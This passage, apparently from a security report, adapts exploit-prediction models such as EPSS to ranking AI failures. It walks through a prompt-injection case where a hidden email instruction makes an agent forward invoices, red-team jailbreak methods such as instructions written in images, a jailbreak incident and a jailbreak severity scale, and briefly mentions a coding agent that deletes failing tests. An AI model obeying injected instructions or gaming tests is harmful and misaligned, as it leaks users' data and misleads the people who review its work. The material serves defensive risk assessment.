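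Signatures are a bigger problem, because a sensor that relies on them can detect an attack only if somebody has written a signature for it. CERT/CC (2022), a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities, made this the core of its critique of EPSS version 2. As CERT/CC understood it, the model estimated the probability that a sensor at a customer of AlienVault or Fortinet would match a signature for a flaw, although EPSS presented its scores as the probability that attackers would exploit the flaw "in the wild". Only about 10% of CVEs had signatures, so the sensors could not have detected attacks on the other 90%.

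If the 10% also held for version 3, the sensors would have logged attempts against nearly two thirds of the flaws they could detect. The model might then be partly predicting which flaws security companies write signatures for. Those companies presumably concentrate on flaws they expect attackers to use, so the scores would still have some use, but they would be less reliable for software the companies pay little attention to.

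The developers knew about this problem from the beginning. For the 2019 model, Jacobs and colleagues removed several features for common web flaws such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a page that other people will view. Security companies usually write one signature for a whole class of flaws, so the logs rarely record which CVE an attacker used. A model trained on those logs would have treated missing records as a lack of attacks.

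Sensors also tend to sit where company networks meet the internet, so they are poorly placed to detect attacks on factory equipment, medical devices or cars, or attacks that need physical access. CERT/CC found that EPSS fairly consistently gave low scores to flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in internet-connected devices. It guessed that the data best represented midsize, English-speaking businesses in North America with ordinary office systems, and advised other organisations to check how many important flaws EPSS missed in their own environment.

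CERT/CC was not a neutral judge of EPSS, because it had developed its own approach to prioritization, SSVC, but its factual points were sound. Later versions of EPSS address some of them by using a wider range of sources. EPSS still needs a CVE, however, so it cannot score misconfigurations or flaws that a vendor is still fixing in private. Outsiders also still cannot check the model against the original attack data, which belong to the companies that supply them.

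Attackers could exploit the prediction model by planting misleading code on GitHub or switching to flaws with low scores. In 2023, Jacobs and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had done either.

### Scores before an attack becomes known

*Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV* (Parla, 2024) examined whether EPSS scores were high before CISA listed a flaw as exploited. The study covered 90 flaws with CVSS scores of 9 or more that CISA added to the KEV catalogue between March 2023 and July 2024. It counted an EPSS score of 36% or more as a warning, because that threshold best balanced efficiency and coverage for EPSS version 3 in its developers' own test.

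EPSS did poorly on new flaws. Of the 57 published in 2023 or later, 42 had consistently low scores before CISA listed them, mostly below 10%. Six had scores of around 36% that jumped the day after the listing, and CISA listed four on the day of publication. Of the 33 older flaws, all but two already had high scores, but some of those scores may have risen only after attacks began. One flaw from 2020 had a 90% score over a year before CISA listed it in 2024, but attackers had already used it widely in the winter of 2020–21. Across all 250 flaws that CISA added in the period, whatever their severity, more than two thirds had scores below 36% just before listing. Parla concluded that EPSS appears to be a trailing indicator of exploitation.

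This agrees with the low scores that Koscinski and colleagues found for listed flaws, and it doesn't contradict the evidence that EPSS is well calibrated. In the December 2022 test, the 8.8% threshold missed about 1,400 exploited flaws among some 178,000 that scored below it. Attackers used fewer than 1% of these low-scoring flaws, so the scores were right on average despite the misses. A study that looks only at exploited flaws will find the misses but none of the many cases in which a low score was correct.

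EPSS's developers had already answered a similar complaint in 2023. Cyentia's post *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* explains that CISA adds a flaw to its KEV catalogue only once, while EPSS forecasts exploitation activity over the coming month. Just under 100 flaws in the catalogue had shown activity in EPSS's data at some point but none in September 2023. Listed flaws with low scores were more likely to need local access or special privileges, or to have no published exploit code.

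That explains low scores for old flaws better than it explains Parla's results. The flaws Parla examined were severe and recent, and most had public exploit code almost immediately. For example, somebody published an exploit for a flaw in the file-sharing program CrushFTP a day after the CVE appeared, but its score stayed low until well after CISA listed the flaw. A serious flaw in Fortinet's security appliances had a score near zero for six months, even though Fortinet supplies data to EPSS.

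According to the EPSS website, in a passage reprinted in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025), EPSS is "pre-threat intelligence", and users who have evidence of exploitation should rely on that evidence instead. The developers had tried adding past attacks to the features, but the model then gave low scores to every flaw without a recorded attack, which defeated the purpose of forecasting. Version 3 still uses some evidence of exploitation, because KEV listings are one of its features. That may be why some scores jumped the day after CISA listed a flaw.

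A low EPSS score is weak evidence that a flaw published this week won't be exploited, so teams need to follow the KEV catalogue and security news for new flaws. EPSS is more useful for sorting through a backlog of older flaws.

### Predicting a working exploit instead

*Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) tries to predict whether anyone will develop a functional exploit, one that achieves the full harm a flaw allows. Much published exploit code only crashes the program to prove that the flaw exists. The paper's data covered 103,137 flaws, of which 32,093 had functional exploits. It included evidence of real attacks for only 4,084 flaws, so a high score from this model is a much weaker sign of an attack than a high EPSS score.

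Their main new idea was to analyse the published code. The existence of such code only weakly predicted a functional exploit, but its content was informative. They measured its length and structure, the functions it called and the words it contained. A variable named "shellcode", for instance, suggests that the code's author has gone well beyond causing a crash. They fed these features into a neural network, along with the text of technical write-ups.

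Thirty days after a flaw became public, the model identified 60% of the flaws that would have functional exploits, with 86% precision. The best competing model had 49% precision. Information published in the first days after disclosure greatly improved the ranking. On the day of disclosure, a flaw that would never have an exploit ranked above 44% of those that would, but ten days later it ranked above only 14%.

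The study also measured how much missing labels reduce precision, which is relevant to the problem with signatures. The researchers deleted all evidence of exploits for cross-site scripting flaws from the training data, then tested the model against the full records. At 80% coverage, precision fell from 83% to 58%.

The researchers recovered most of the lost precision, raising it to 75%, by changing the penalty for errors. Normally, if a model gives a 90% probability to a flaw labelled "no exploit", the training program applies a penalty of −ln(1 − 0.9), or about 2.3. If the researchers believe that 90% of the exploits for this type of flaw are missing from the records, they multiply the model's probability by the 10% chance that an exploit would have been recorded. The penalty falls to −ln(1 − 0.09), or about 0.09, so training pushes the model less strongly towards a label that is probably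 wrong. The researchers had to know which type of flaw had missing records, but they needed to check only 29 cases by hand to estimate how many were missing.

### Estimating whether exploitation has already happened

Jonathan Spring, who wrote the CERT/CC critique, later worked with Peter Mell on a metric called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV). It estimates the probability that attackers have already used a flaw, which could help to find gaps in the KEV catalogue. Mell and Spring take a flaw's EPSS score at the start of each 30-day period since publication and combine the scores in the same way as the three flaws on the server:

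LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If the last period is incomplete, the LEV calculation reduces that period's score in proportion. One flaw in a WordPress plugin never scored above 0.16 in any of its 20 periods, but its LEV was 0.70.

Mell and Spring argue that the result is a lower bound because EPSS scores should be too low for flaws that attackers have already used. A past attack makes another more likely, and EPSS mostly ignores past attacks. Their argument is incomplete, because if EPSS is calibrated across all flaws and its scores are too low for those with past attacks, they must be too high for those without.

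Suppose 20 similar flaws each have a score of 5% every month, and attackers use one of them each month. If they choose at random, they will have used about 13 of the 20 after 20 months, which matches the formula's 64%. If they use the same one every month, the scores are just as well calibrated and the formula still gives 64%, but the true share is 5%. Real attackers are probably closer to the second pattern, given how many days of activity the sensors log for each flaw, so LEV may be far too high for many flaws. Mell and Spring list a false assumption of independence as a possible error and state that the margin of error is unknown.

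LEV also misses many flaws that attackers are known to have used, covering less than 60% of the KEV catalogue even with a threshold of 10%. Mell and Spring recommend it only as an addition to lists like KEV. Testing it properly would require a large set of flaws, some attacked and many not, with the date of the first attack on each attacked flaw. They were still looking for companies to provide one.

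### What a prediction model needs

Anyone who wants to build a similar model for AI failures would need stable identifiers, many cases, dated outcomes and features known in advance.

Shared CVE numbers let the EPSS team match an alert from a Fortinet sensor to exploit code on GitHub and a description in the NVD. Without these identifiers, someone would have to decide, millions of times, whether two reports concerned the same flaw.

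The number of exploited cases limits how many features the model can use. Version 1 of EPSS had 16 features and data on 921 exploited flaws, while version 3 had 1,477 features and records of attacks on more than 12,000 flaws. The data must also include cases that nobody exploited, and the developers need a way to distinguish these from cases where nobody was looking for exploitation.

To test whether a forecast would have come in time, developers need to know when exploits first appeared, and these dates can be hard to find. Suciu and colleagues could find them for only about 10% of the flaws that had an exploit. They also left flaws from the most recent year out of each round of training, because exploits for some of them might still appear.

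Each feature must have the value it had on the day of the forecast. Suppose a developer tests a model on attacks from 2022 but uses today's number of references for each flaw. Some of those references will be news reports about the attacks, so the test will make the model look better at prediction than it is. EPSS avoids this by reconstructing the features for each day.

Exploit prediction models also need work after their first release. Suciu and colleagues found that they needed to retrain theirs every six months. Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation* says that a calibrated exploitation forecast "is expensive to build", and that this is why dozens of security companies use EPSS instead of building their own.

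## Describing an AI failure together with its deployment

A CVE refers to a flaw in a particular product, so two people assessing it are usually looking at the same thing. A description like "the model follows instructions hidden in documents" is much vaguer, because one company may use that model to summarise news while another lets it manage a mailbox. Before estimating how likely a failure is to be exploited, a team needs to record which system has the failure and what would have to happen for it to cause harm.

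### One weakness in two email assistants

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, define a deployment by six parts:

S = (M, C, D, T, A, H)

M is the model, and C is context construction, meaning how the system assembles the text the model receives. D is the data the system can read, T is its tools, and A is the authority people have delegated to it. H is human oversight, including the response to incidents. Tools and authority need separate entries because two agents may have the same email tool, but one may be free to write to anyone and the other only to colleagues.

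Suppose a company uses the same model in two email assistants, one that only summarises messages and one that can also send them:

| Part | Summariser | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Same model and version | Same model and version |
| Context construction | User's request, then the text of new messages | The same, plus whatever its tools return |
| Data sources | Today's unread messages | The whole mailbox |
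| Tools | None | Mailbox search and sending email |
| Delegated authority | None outside the chat | Can write to any address as the user |
| Human oversight | User reads the summary | User can check the sent folder afterwards |

A stranger sends both assistants a message with a hidden instruction to forward the user's last ten invoices. If the model obeys such instructions 10% of the time, a test of the model alone would give the same result for both. But the summariser can't access old invoices or forward anything, while the agent can find the invoices and send them before the user notices.

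The summariser can still cause harm. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a scammer whose hidden instruction makes an email summariser show a malicious link. The attack works only if the user clicks the link, and the harm depends on where it leads. The company should therefore record two failures with different preconditions, even though both come from the same weakness in the model.

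Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give public chatbots without tools a typical priority of "medium" and email agents "high". They argue that an injection that rarely works against a well-connected agent can matter more than a jailbreak that often works on an isolated chatbot. The priorities are their own judgement and don't come from attack data. They also describe risk as a function of exposure, attacker feasibility, impact, the maturity of defences, and how well the organisation could reconstruct an incident. They don't specify the function, so readers can use it as a checklist but not to calculate a score.

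### What else has to be true

The six parts describe the system but not the attacker. For each failure, the team also needs to write down its preconditions, the things that must be true before it can cause harm. Four questions cover most of them, answered here for the email agent:

- Who can supply the input? Anyone who knows the user's email address.
- What access do they need? Only the ability to send a message. Other attacks might require an account, thousands of queries, write access to a document store, or influence over the training data.
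- Which tool or permission turns the model's output into harm? The permission to send mail to outside addresses without approval.
- Which safeguard must also fail? The spam filter has to let the message in, and any check on outgoing attachments has to let the invoices out.

The third answer often suggests the easiest fix. If the agent could write only to colleagues, this attack would fail even if the model obeyed every hidden instruction.

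The same questions apply to failures without an attacker, except that "who can supply the input" becomes "which tasks trigger the failure". The coding agent that deletes a failing test does so on tasks where a test is hard to pass. The agent also needs permission to change test files, and the person reviewing its code has to miss the deletion. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scheme with such cases in mind. It records the system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact, and the actor can be an ordinary user who means no harm.

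### Attack-defence trees

Unlike a list, an attack-defence tree shows which preconditions are alternatives and which must all hold. It has the attacker's goal at the top and the steps that lead to it on branches below, with each defence attached to the step it obstructs.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) draws such trees for a medical assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians and can read health records. It scores each step with the CVSS exploitability formula, which has a maximum of 3.89, using the ratings of comparable software flaws. When an attacker can choose between several steps, the branch gets the highest of their scores, because the attacker will choose the easiest. When all the steps are necessary, the branch gets the lowest score, because the hardest step determines how difficult the attack is.

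In one path, an attacker uses prompt injection to change medical advice. The attacker first has to control what reaches the model, and the tree gives five ways to do this:

| Way in | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Take over the user's computer | 3.89 |
| Take over the user's account | 2.84 |
| Be a malicious user with a real account | 2.84 |
| Intercept the web session | 2.22 |
| Steal a session or API key | 2.07 |

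The maximum is 3.89. The next step, getting the model to follow a malicious prompt, also scores 3.89, so the whole path does too. Nagaraja and Bahsi add the impact score only once, at the goal, because counting it at every step would inflate the scores of long paths. The impact here is 3.60, so the path scores 7.5 out of 10.

Nagaraja and Bahsi then recalculated the path's exploitability with defences in place. Guardrails on the prompt lowered it to 2.22, and strengthening all five ways in lowered it to 1.62. Doing both and requiring human approval for important actions left it at 1.62, because the minimum hadn't changed. They see this as an advantage because it helps teams avoid paying for a second control that doesn't make the attack any harder.

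The scores are less useful for ranking. Many paths scored about 7.5, including some with different causes. The method also uses exploitability subscores as a stand-in for likelihood, although Allodi and Massacci found that these subscores hardly differed between flaws attackers used and flaws they ignored.

One of the rules can lower a path's score when an attacker gains another entry point. Under this rule, the injection step counts as easy only if most of the entry points are easy, so a tie counts as hard. In a simplified example, a path with one easy entry point and one hard one scores 2.1, but it would score 2.8 with only the easy one. A team can avoid this problem by scoring each entry point as a separate path and using the highest score.

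### Taking the minimum or multiplying

A team that can estimate probabilities has another way to combine the steps of a chain, which is to multiply conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. Suppose the company adds a filter on attachments that its email agent sends, and makes these estimates for a single malicious message:

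- The message gets past the spam filter and the agent reads it: 50%
- If the agent reads it, the model obeys: 10%
- If the model obeys, the attachment filter lets the invoices out: 20%

The chance that all three happen is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, or 1%. Taking the minimum would give 10%.

The minimum is a quick upper limit on the product, because a chain can't be more likely than its least likely step. But it hides the benefit of additional safeguards. If the company adds an approval step that stops half of the remaining attacks, the chance of success falls to 0.5%, while the minimum stays at 10%. The human approval in the medical example might have made a similar difference that the score couldn't reflect.

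Taking the maximum probability across several alternative routes can understate the chance that an attacker succeeds, because it leaves out the additional routes. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 9.6%, but the maximum is still 1%. The maximum is a better approximation when a single attacker will pick one route and has only one try.

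Multiplying the probabilities of related steps as if they were independent can give the wrong result. The 20% for the attachment filter, for example, might come from a test on ordinary outgoing mail. If the filter runs on the same model as the agent, a message that fools the agent could well fool the filter too. If the filter lets the invoices out in 90% of such cases, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is 4.5%. The team should test the filter on messages that have already fooled the agent.

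Errors also multiply. If each of the three estimates is half what it should be, the result is an eighth of the true figure. Multiplying many cautious-looking guesses can make almost any failure seem negligible, so it helps to calculate the product with high and low values for each estimate.

The 1% is also the chance that a single message succeeds. An attacker who sends 200 messages has an 87% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. When retrying is easy and nobody is watching for it, exploitation depends more on whether the attack is possible at all, so rating the hardest step may be more informative than the chance for a single attempt. Multiplication is better for ranking failures by likelihood if the team also estimates the number of attempts. Minimum and maximum suit an early design review, when the team can only rate steps as easy or hard.

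### Attackers in research and in practice

These estimates depend on what kind of attacker the team has in mind. Much academic research has assumed an attacker who computes gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would change the model's output. The attacker can use gradients to calculate an input that fools the model, but computing them usually requires full access to the model's internals.

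In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues asked whether attackers do this in practice. They found no case in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents reported in the news. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep learning system to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the system had given uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined 100 pages more closely and found tricks, some of them decades old, such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

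They also analysed a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually counted queries, which therefore missed the time people spent on the attack. The researchers also reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences on attacks against machine learning. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

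Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence can't show that gradient attacks never happen. News reports rarely explain how an attack worked. The 9,000 pages also came only from those the detector flagged as suspicious enough for human review, so an attack that fooled it completely would not have been among them.

More recent work on language models supports the same general view. Bullwinkel and colleagues are part of Microsoft's AI red team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's products by attacking them and had tested more than 100 by October 2024. They found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient methods, and sometimes better. One model that could read images usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the same instructions were written on a picture. In another test, the team used prompts in a less common language to discover a system's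 internal functions, injected instructions that made it write a script calling them, and ran the script to extract private user data. Testing the model alone would have missed most of these steps.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of jailbreaks in two of four leading models. These jailbreaks worked across many kinds of harmful request.

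Both groups are professional testers, so their results show which attacks are feasible, not what criminals do or how often. Bullwinkel and colleagues come closer to evidence of real attacks when they note that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than the strings of odd characters that gradient methods produce. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim, from earlier work led by Apruzzese, that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detection.

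Researchers and companies still have different priorities. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that most research on attacks concerns inputs that fool a model, while practitioners worry most about poisoned training data and stolen models. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviewed 85 papers on the security of AI agents and found that coverage of the layer that takes in information and the layer that carries out actions differed fourteen-fold. The number of papers about an attack is therefore a poor guide to how likely it is.

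A team can start with the attack that would work with the least effort and treat any need for gradients as one more precondition. That precondition is easy to meet if the developer has published the model's weights, because anyone can compute gradients on their own copy.

### What a flaw report should contain

Outsiders find many failures, but their reports often leave out the deployment. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that fixing a problem requires knowing the model, the version, how the reporter reached it (website, API or another company's product) and the reporter's location, which determines the applicable law. Of these details, most forms have a standard field only for the model's name. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but only two included one for whether the flaw was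 already public, which recipients consider critical for setting priorities.

Their own tool, FLARE-AI, is meant to keep the form short without losing this information. It accepts flaws of every kind, an approach informed by the team's 2025 proposal on flaw reporting. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are required, covering the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. A full report can have up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw, the attacker's resources and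 any plans to publish.

The first two questions help with ranking because they separate what has happened from what could happen, but reporters can still confuse the two. In the sample report that Longpre and colleagues provide, somebody has extracted part of a model's weights through OpenAI's API. The report classifies this as a real-world incident with actual harm, although it lists testing as the method of discovery. Under CISA's standard for software, a researcher's test is not exploitation. The sample also lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, while its description attributes the weights to two other models, ada and babbage.

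None of the categories Longpre and colleagues compared across the forms specifically covers the affected system's tools and permissions. A company that uses FLARE-AI reports for ranking would have to add these details and record which safeguards were active. It should also record the number of attempts and successes, because a screenshot of one success shows only that the failure is possible. A record such as "The agent forwarded the invoices in 12 of 120 attempts" supports an estimate of likelihood.

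The flaw-reporting tool came out on 1 July 2026. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, describe it as a demo that so far delivers reports to only a few organisations. It can send reports to CERT/CC, whose staff can pass them to every affected developer. They can also issue a CVE, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. If they regularly issue CVEs for AI failures, more of these failures will have the stable identifiers that exploit prediction depends on.

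### Common errors in describing failures

Counting every successful prompt as a separate failure makes a list long and misleading. Suppose testers find 300 prompts that get a chatbot to write phishing emails, and 290 of them use the same role-playing trick. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. If one such fix would stop all 290, they belong in one entry, with the prompts attached as evidence. The number of prompts may indicate how easy the trick is to find, but it could equally reflect how long the testers spent on it.

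Grouping failures by attack name can create the opposite problem by combining failures that need different fixes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) examined five documented attacks and found that some with the same label in a widely used industry list needed entirely different defences. For example, a single "prompt injection" entry could cover both a user who types a malicious request and a stranger who plants one in a document. A better test for grouping two failures is whether they have the same preconditions and whether the same fix would stop both.

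Teams may also mistakenly lower a failure's likelihood rating after blocking only one of several routes to it. When Nagaraja and Bahsi strengthened one way into the medical assistant, the path's score barely improved, because the attacker could use another. The opposite mistake is to leave a working safeguard out of the rating, which happens easily when testers use the model directly but customers use it through a product with its own filters.

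Descriptions also go out of date when the deployment changes, even if the model stays the same. Recording the six parts with a date lets the team see which entries a change affects.

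## Estimating what a jailbreak gives an attacker and how hard it is to use

Once a team has described a jailbreak and the system it affects, the team can estimate how likely attackers are to use it. That depends on whether the jailbreak gives attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere and on how much work it takes to use. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which the AI developer Anthropic drafted with partner companies and published in early July 2026, grades both. It came out just after a dispute over one jailbreak had taken an Anthropic model offline for almost three weeks.

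### The dispute over Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work, while Claude Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set the classifiers to also block many requests that were probably harmless, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin.

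Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of the report, it imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using either version, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both versions for everyone. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, this was the first time the government had used such powers to restrict an AI model.

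Anthropic spent the next two weeks checking the report. It found that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

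Many outsiders agreed with Anthropic. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security practitioners called the controls misguided and saw no unique hacking ability in the reported jailbreaks. Willison (2026) quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris, who argued that the requests were ordinary defensive work and that a model unable to do such work would be worse at fixing bugs.

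The government still had reason to worry. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of an exploit and combine them into a complete attack. This ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for not releasing the model generally. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic itself restricted. Officials had also heard about the bypass from what they called a "highly credible trusted partner", and CNAS reports that Anthropic did not immediately fix it or withdraw the model.

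Anthropic's comparison is also limited to the outputs in Amazon's report, which it shows were nothing new. Officials had to consider whether someone who kept using the same technique might obtain more than the researchers did, and on 12 June nobody could rule that out. The later evidence favours Anthropic's view that this jailbreak was minor, although most of that evidence comes from Anthropic.

The jailbreak had given attackers very little, but Anthropic still fixed it by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

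### The four axes

Developers can't avoid such judgements by eliminating jailbreaks. In June 2026 the NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts. The CJS scale is meant to help developers and governments agree on which jailbreaks matter. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and scores each on four axes:

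| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Output at the level of a domain expert, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

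Capability gain is about expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization is about expertise in using language models. A jailbreak could be very hard to use and still produce something a professional hacker would value. Another might work for anyone who pastes in a paragraph, but give them only what they could get from a free vulnerability scanner.

Graders judge ease of weaponization as if the attacker already had the recipe. The difficulty of getting the recipe counts only under discoverability, so the same obstacle doesn't lower the score twice.

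The quality of the output affects capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 possible vulnerabilities and only three are real, the attacker still needs expert judgement to find the three, so Anthropic lowers the score in such cases.

### From four scores to one level

Graders add the four scores and convert the total into a level: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic's examples range from a jailbreak that produces a database attack found in common tutorials (CJS-0) to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (CJS-4), according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

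If a jailbreak gets zero for capability gain, graders stop scoring and rate it CJS-0, however broad, easy to use and well known it is. They continue scoring after a zero on any other axis, such as breadth, where a technique gets zero if it works on only a single vulnerability.

CVSS also adds its parts together, which is a poor way to combine likelihood with harm. Addition makes more sense in the CJS scale because Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding points amounts to multiplying risks. If each point tripled the risk, for example, a jailbreak with one more point for capability gain and one more for discoverability would be nine times as risky. The stop at zero also fits this reading, since anything multiplied by zero is zero.

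Adding the scores works only if a point represents the same multiple on every axis, and Anthropic has presented no data showing this. Totals can also hide differences that matter. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 1 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability, while another scores 2, 1, 1 and 2. Both total 6, though the first is a powerful technique that almost nobody knows and the second is a moderately useful one that other people may already be trying. A team should therefore keep the four scores next to the level.

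A ranking should also avoid multiplying the level by a separate estimate of likelihood, because the level already includes ease and discoverability and this would count them twice. Capability gain and breadth can instead inform the estimate of harm, while ease and discoverability inform the estimate of likelihood.

### A level can go up but not down

The calculated level is a floor. Graders may raise it if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic suggests three reasons for raising it:

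- The jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no way to fix it soon.
- It combines with other unfixed jailbreaks to create a materially worse risk.

The rule makes it harder for a developer to downplay an embarrassing result, but it also raises the average level. Suppose the formula rates 20 of 100 jailbreaks one level too high and another 20 one level too low. If graders notice half of the errors, they can correct ten of the low ratings and none of the high ones, which leaves 20 ratings too high and 10 too low.

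The second reason can move a jailbreak up the list because nobody can fix it, which is awkward for a team deciding what to fix first. Such a jailbreak may still need a response, such as limiting who can use the model, but it shouldn't take engineers away from problems they can fix.

### The Log4Shell example

The floor applies to a single assessment, so a new assessment can give a lower level if circumstances change. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021 in a logging tool used by a huge number of programs.

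Suppose a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then, so the capability gain would be large and the level high. If a jailbroken model found Log4Shell today, the capability gain would be zero, because scanners already detect it and anyone can read about it. Scoring would stop there, and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

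Log4Shell's CVSS base score has stayed at 10 because the flaw hasn't changed. The jailbreak's CJS level falls because it measures what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing options. A low CJS level is no reason to delay a patch, since Log4Shell remains dangerous to anyone who hasn't patched it, even when a jailbreak that finds it is harmless.

A jailbreak's level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools that graders compared it with. Amazon's jailbreak would probably have scored at or near zero for capability gain in June 2026, given what weaker models could do. Two years earlier, the same output might have scored much higher.

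Scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to what other tools already offer has a drawback when many developers do it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety non-profit FAR.AI, reports how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. If two developers have equally capable models that are both easy to jailbreak, each can give its own jailbreak a low score because the other model offers the same help. Fixing either model alone would achieve little, but fixing both would take the ability away from attackers. The relative score therefore suits a single developer's list better than a government's.

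### CNAS's proposals for the next incident

CNAS published its analysis while Fable 5 was still offline. It mainly criticised the government for having no settled way to find out how serious a reported jailbreak was. It proposed that CAISI, the US centre that tests AI models for the Department of Commerce, and the National Security Agency set up a permanent process. They would receive each report, reproduce the jailbreak and variants of it, and try it on models from across the industry. They would then judge its severity, share the findings within government and decide what to publish.

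The first steps would have resolved much of the dispute in June. Trying variants shows whether a technique can do more than the original report revealed, and testing other companies' models shows whether they already produce the same output.

CNAS would judge severity on four axes. Universality is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in a single field, or across fields. Depth is whether it lasts for only one exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the output is, taking into account whether people could already get it elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

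Depth has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft, although a multi-step attack may need a jailbreak that keeps working for hours. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported that the UK's AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges but needed days to extend the jailbreak to longer agent tasks. A team ranking failures in an agent should record depth separately.

The government's response would then depend on the assessment. In mild cases, the developer would patch the jailbreak. More serious cases could call for checking users' identities or withdrawing the model. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would reduce the harm even if the jailbreak still worked.

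### Repeated tries

Some of what the axes grade can be measured. For ease of weaponization, a natural starting point is the share of attempts that succeed, but, as with the email agent, a low share can be misleading because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a jailbreak works 2% of the time, an attacker who tries it 100 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

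Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes rates of this kind, measured by attacking models with a set of known jailbreaks. In November 2026 the chance that one attempt would get help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Applying the formula gives:

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
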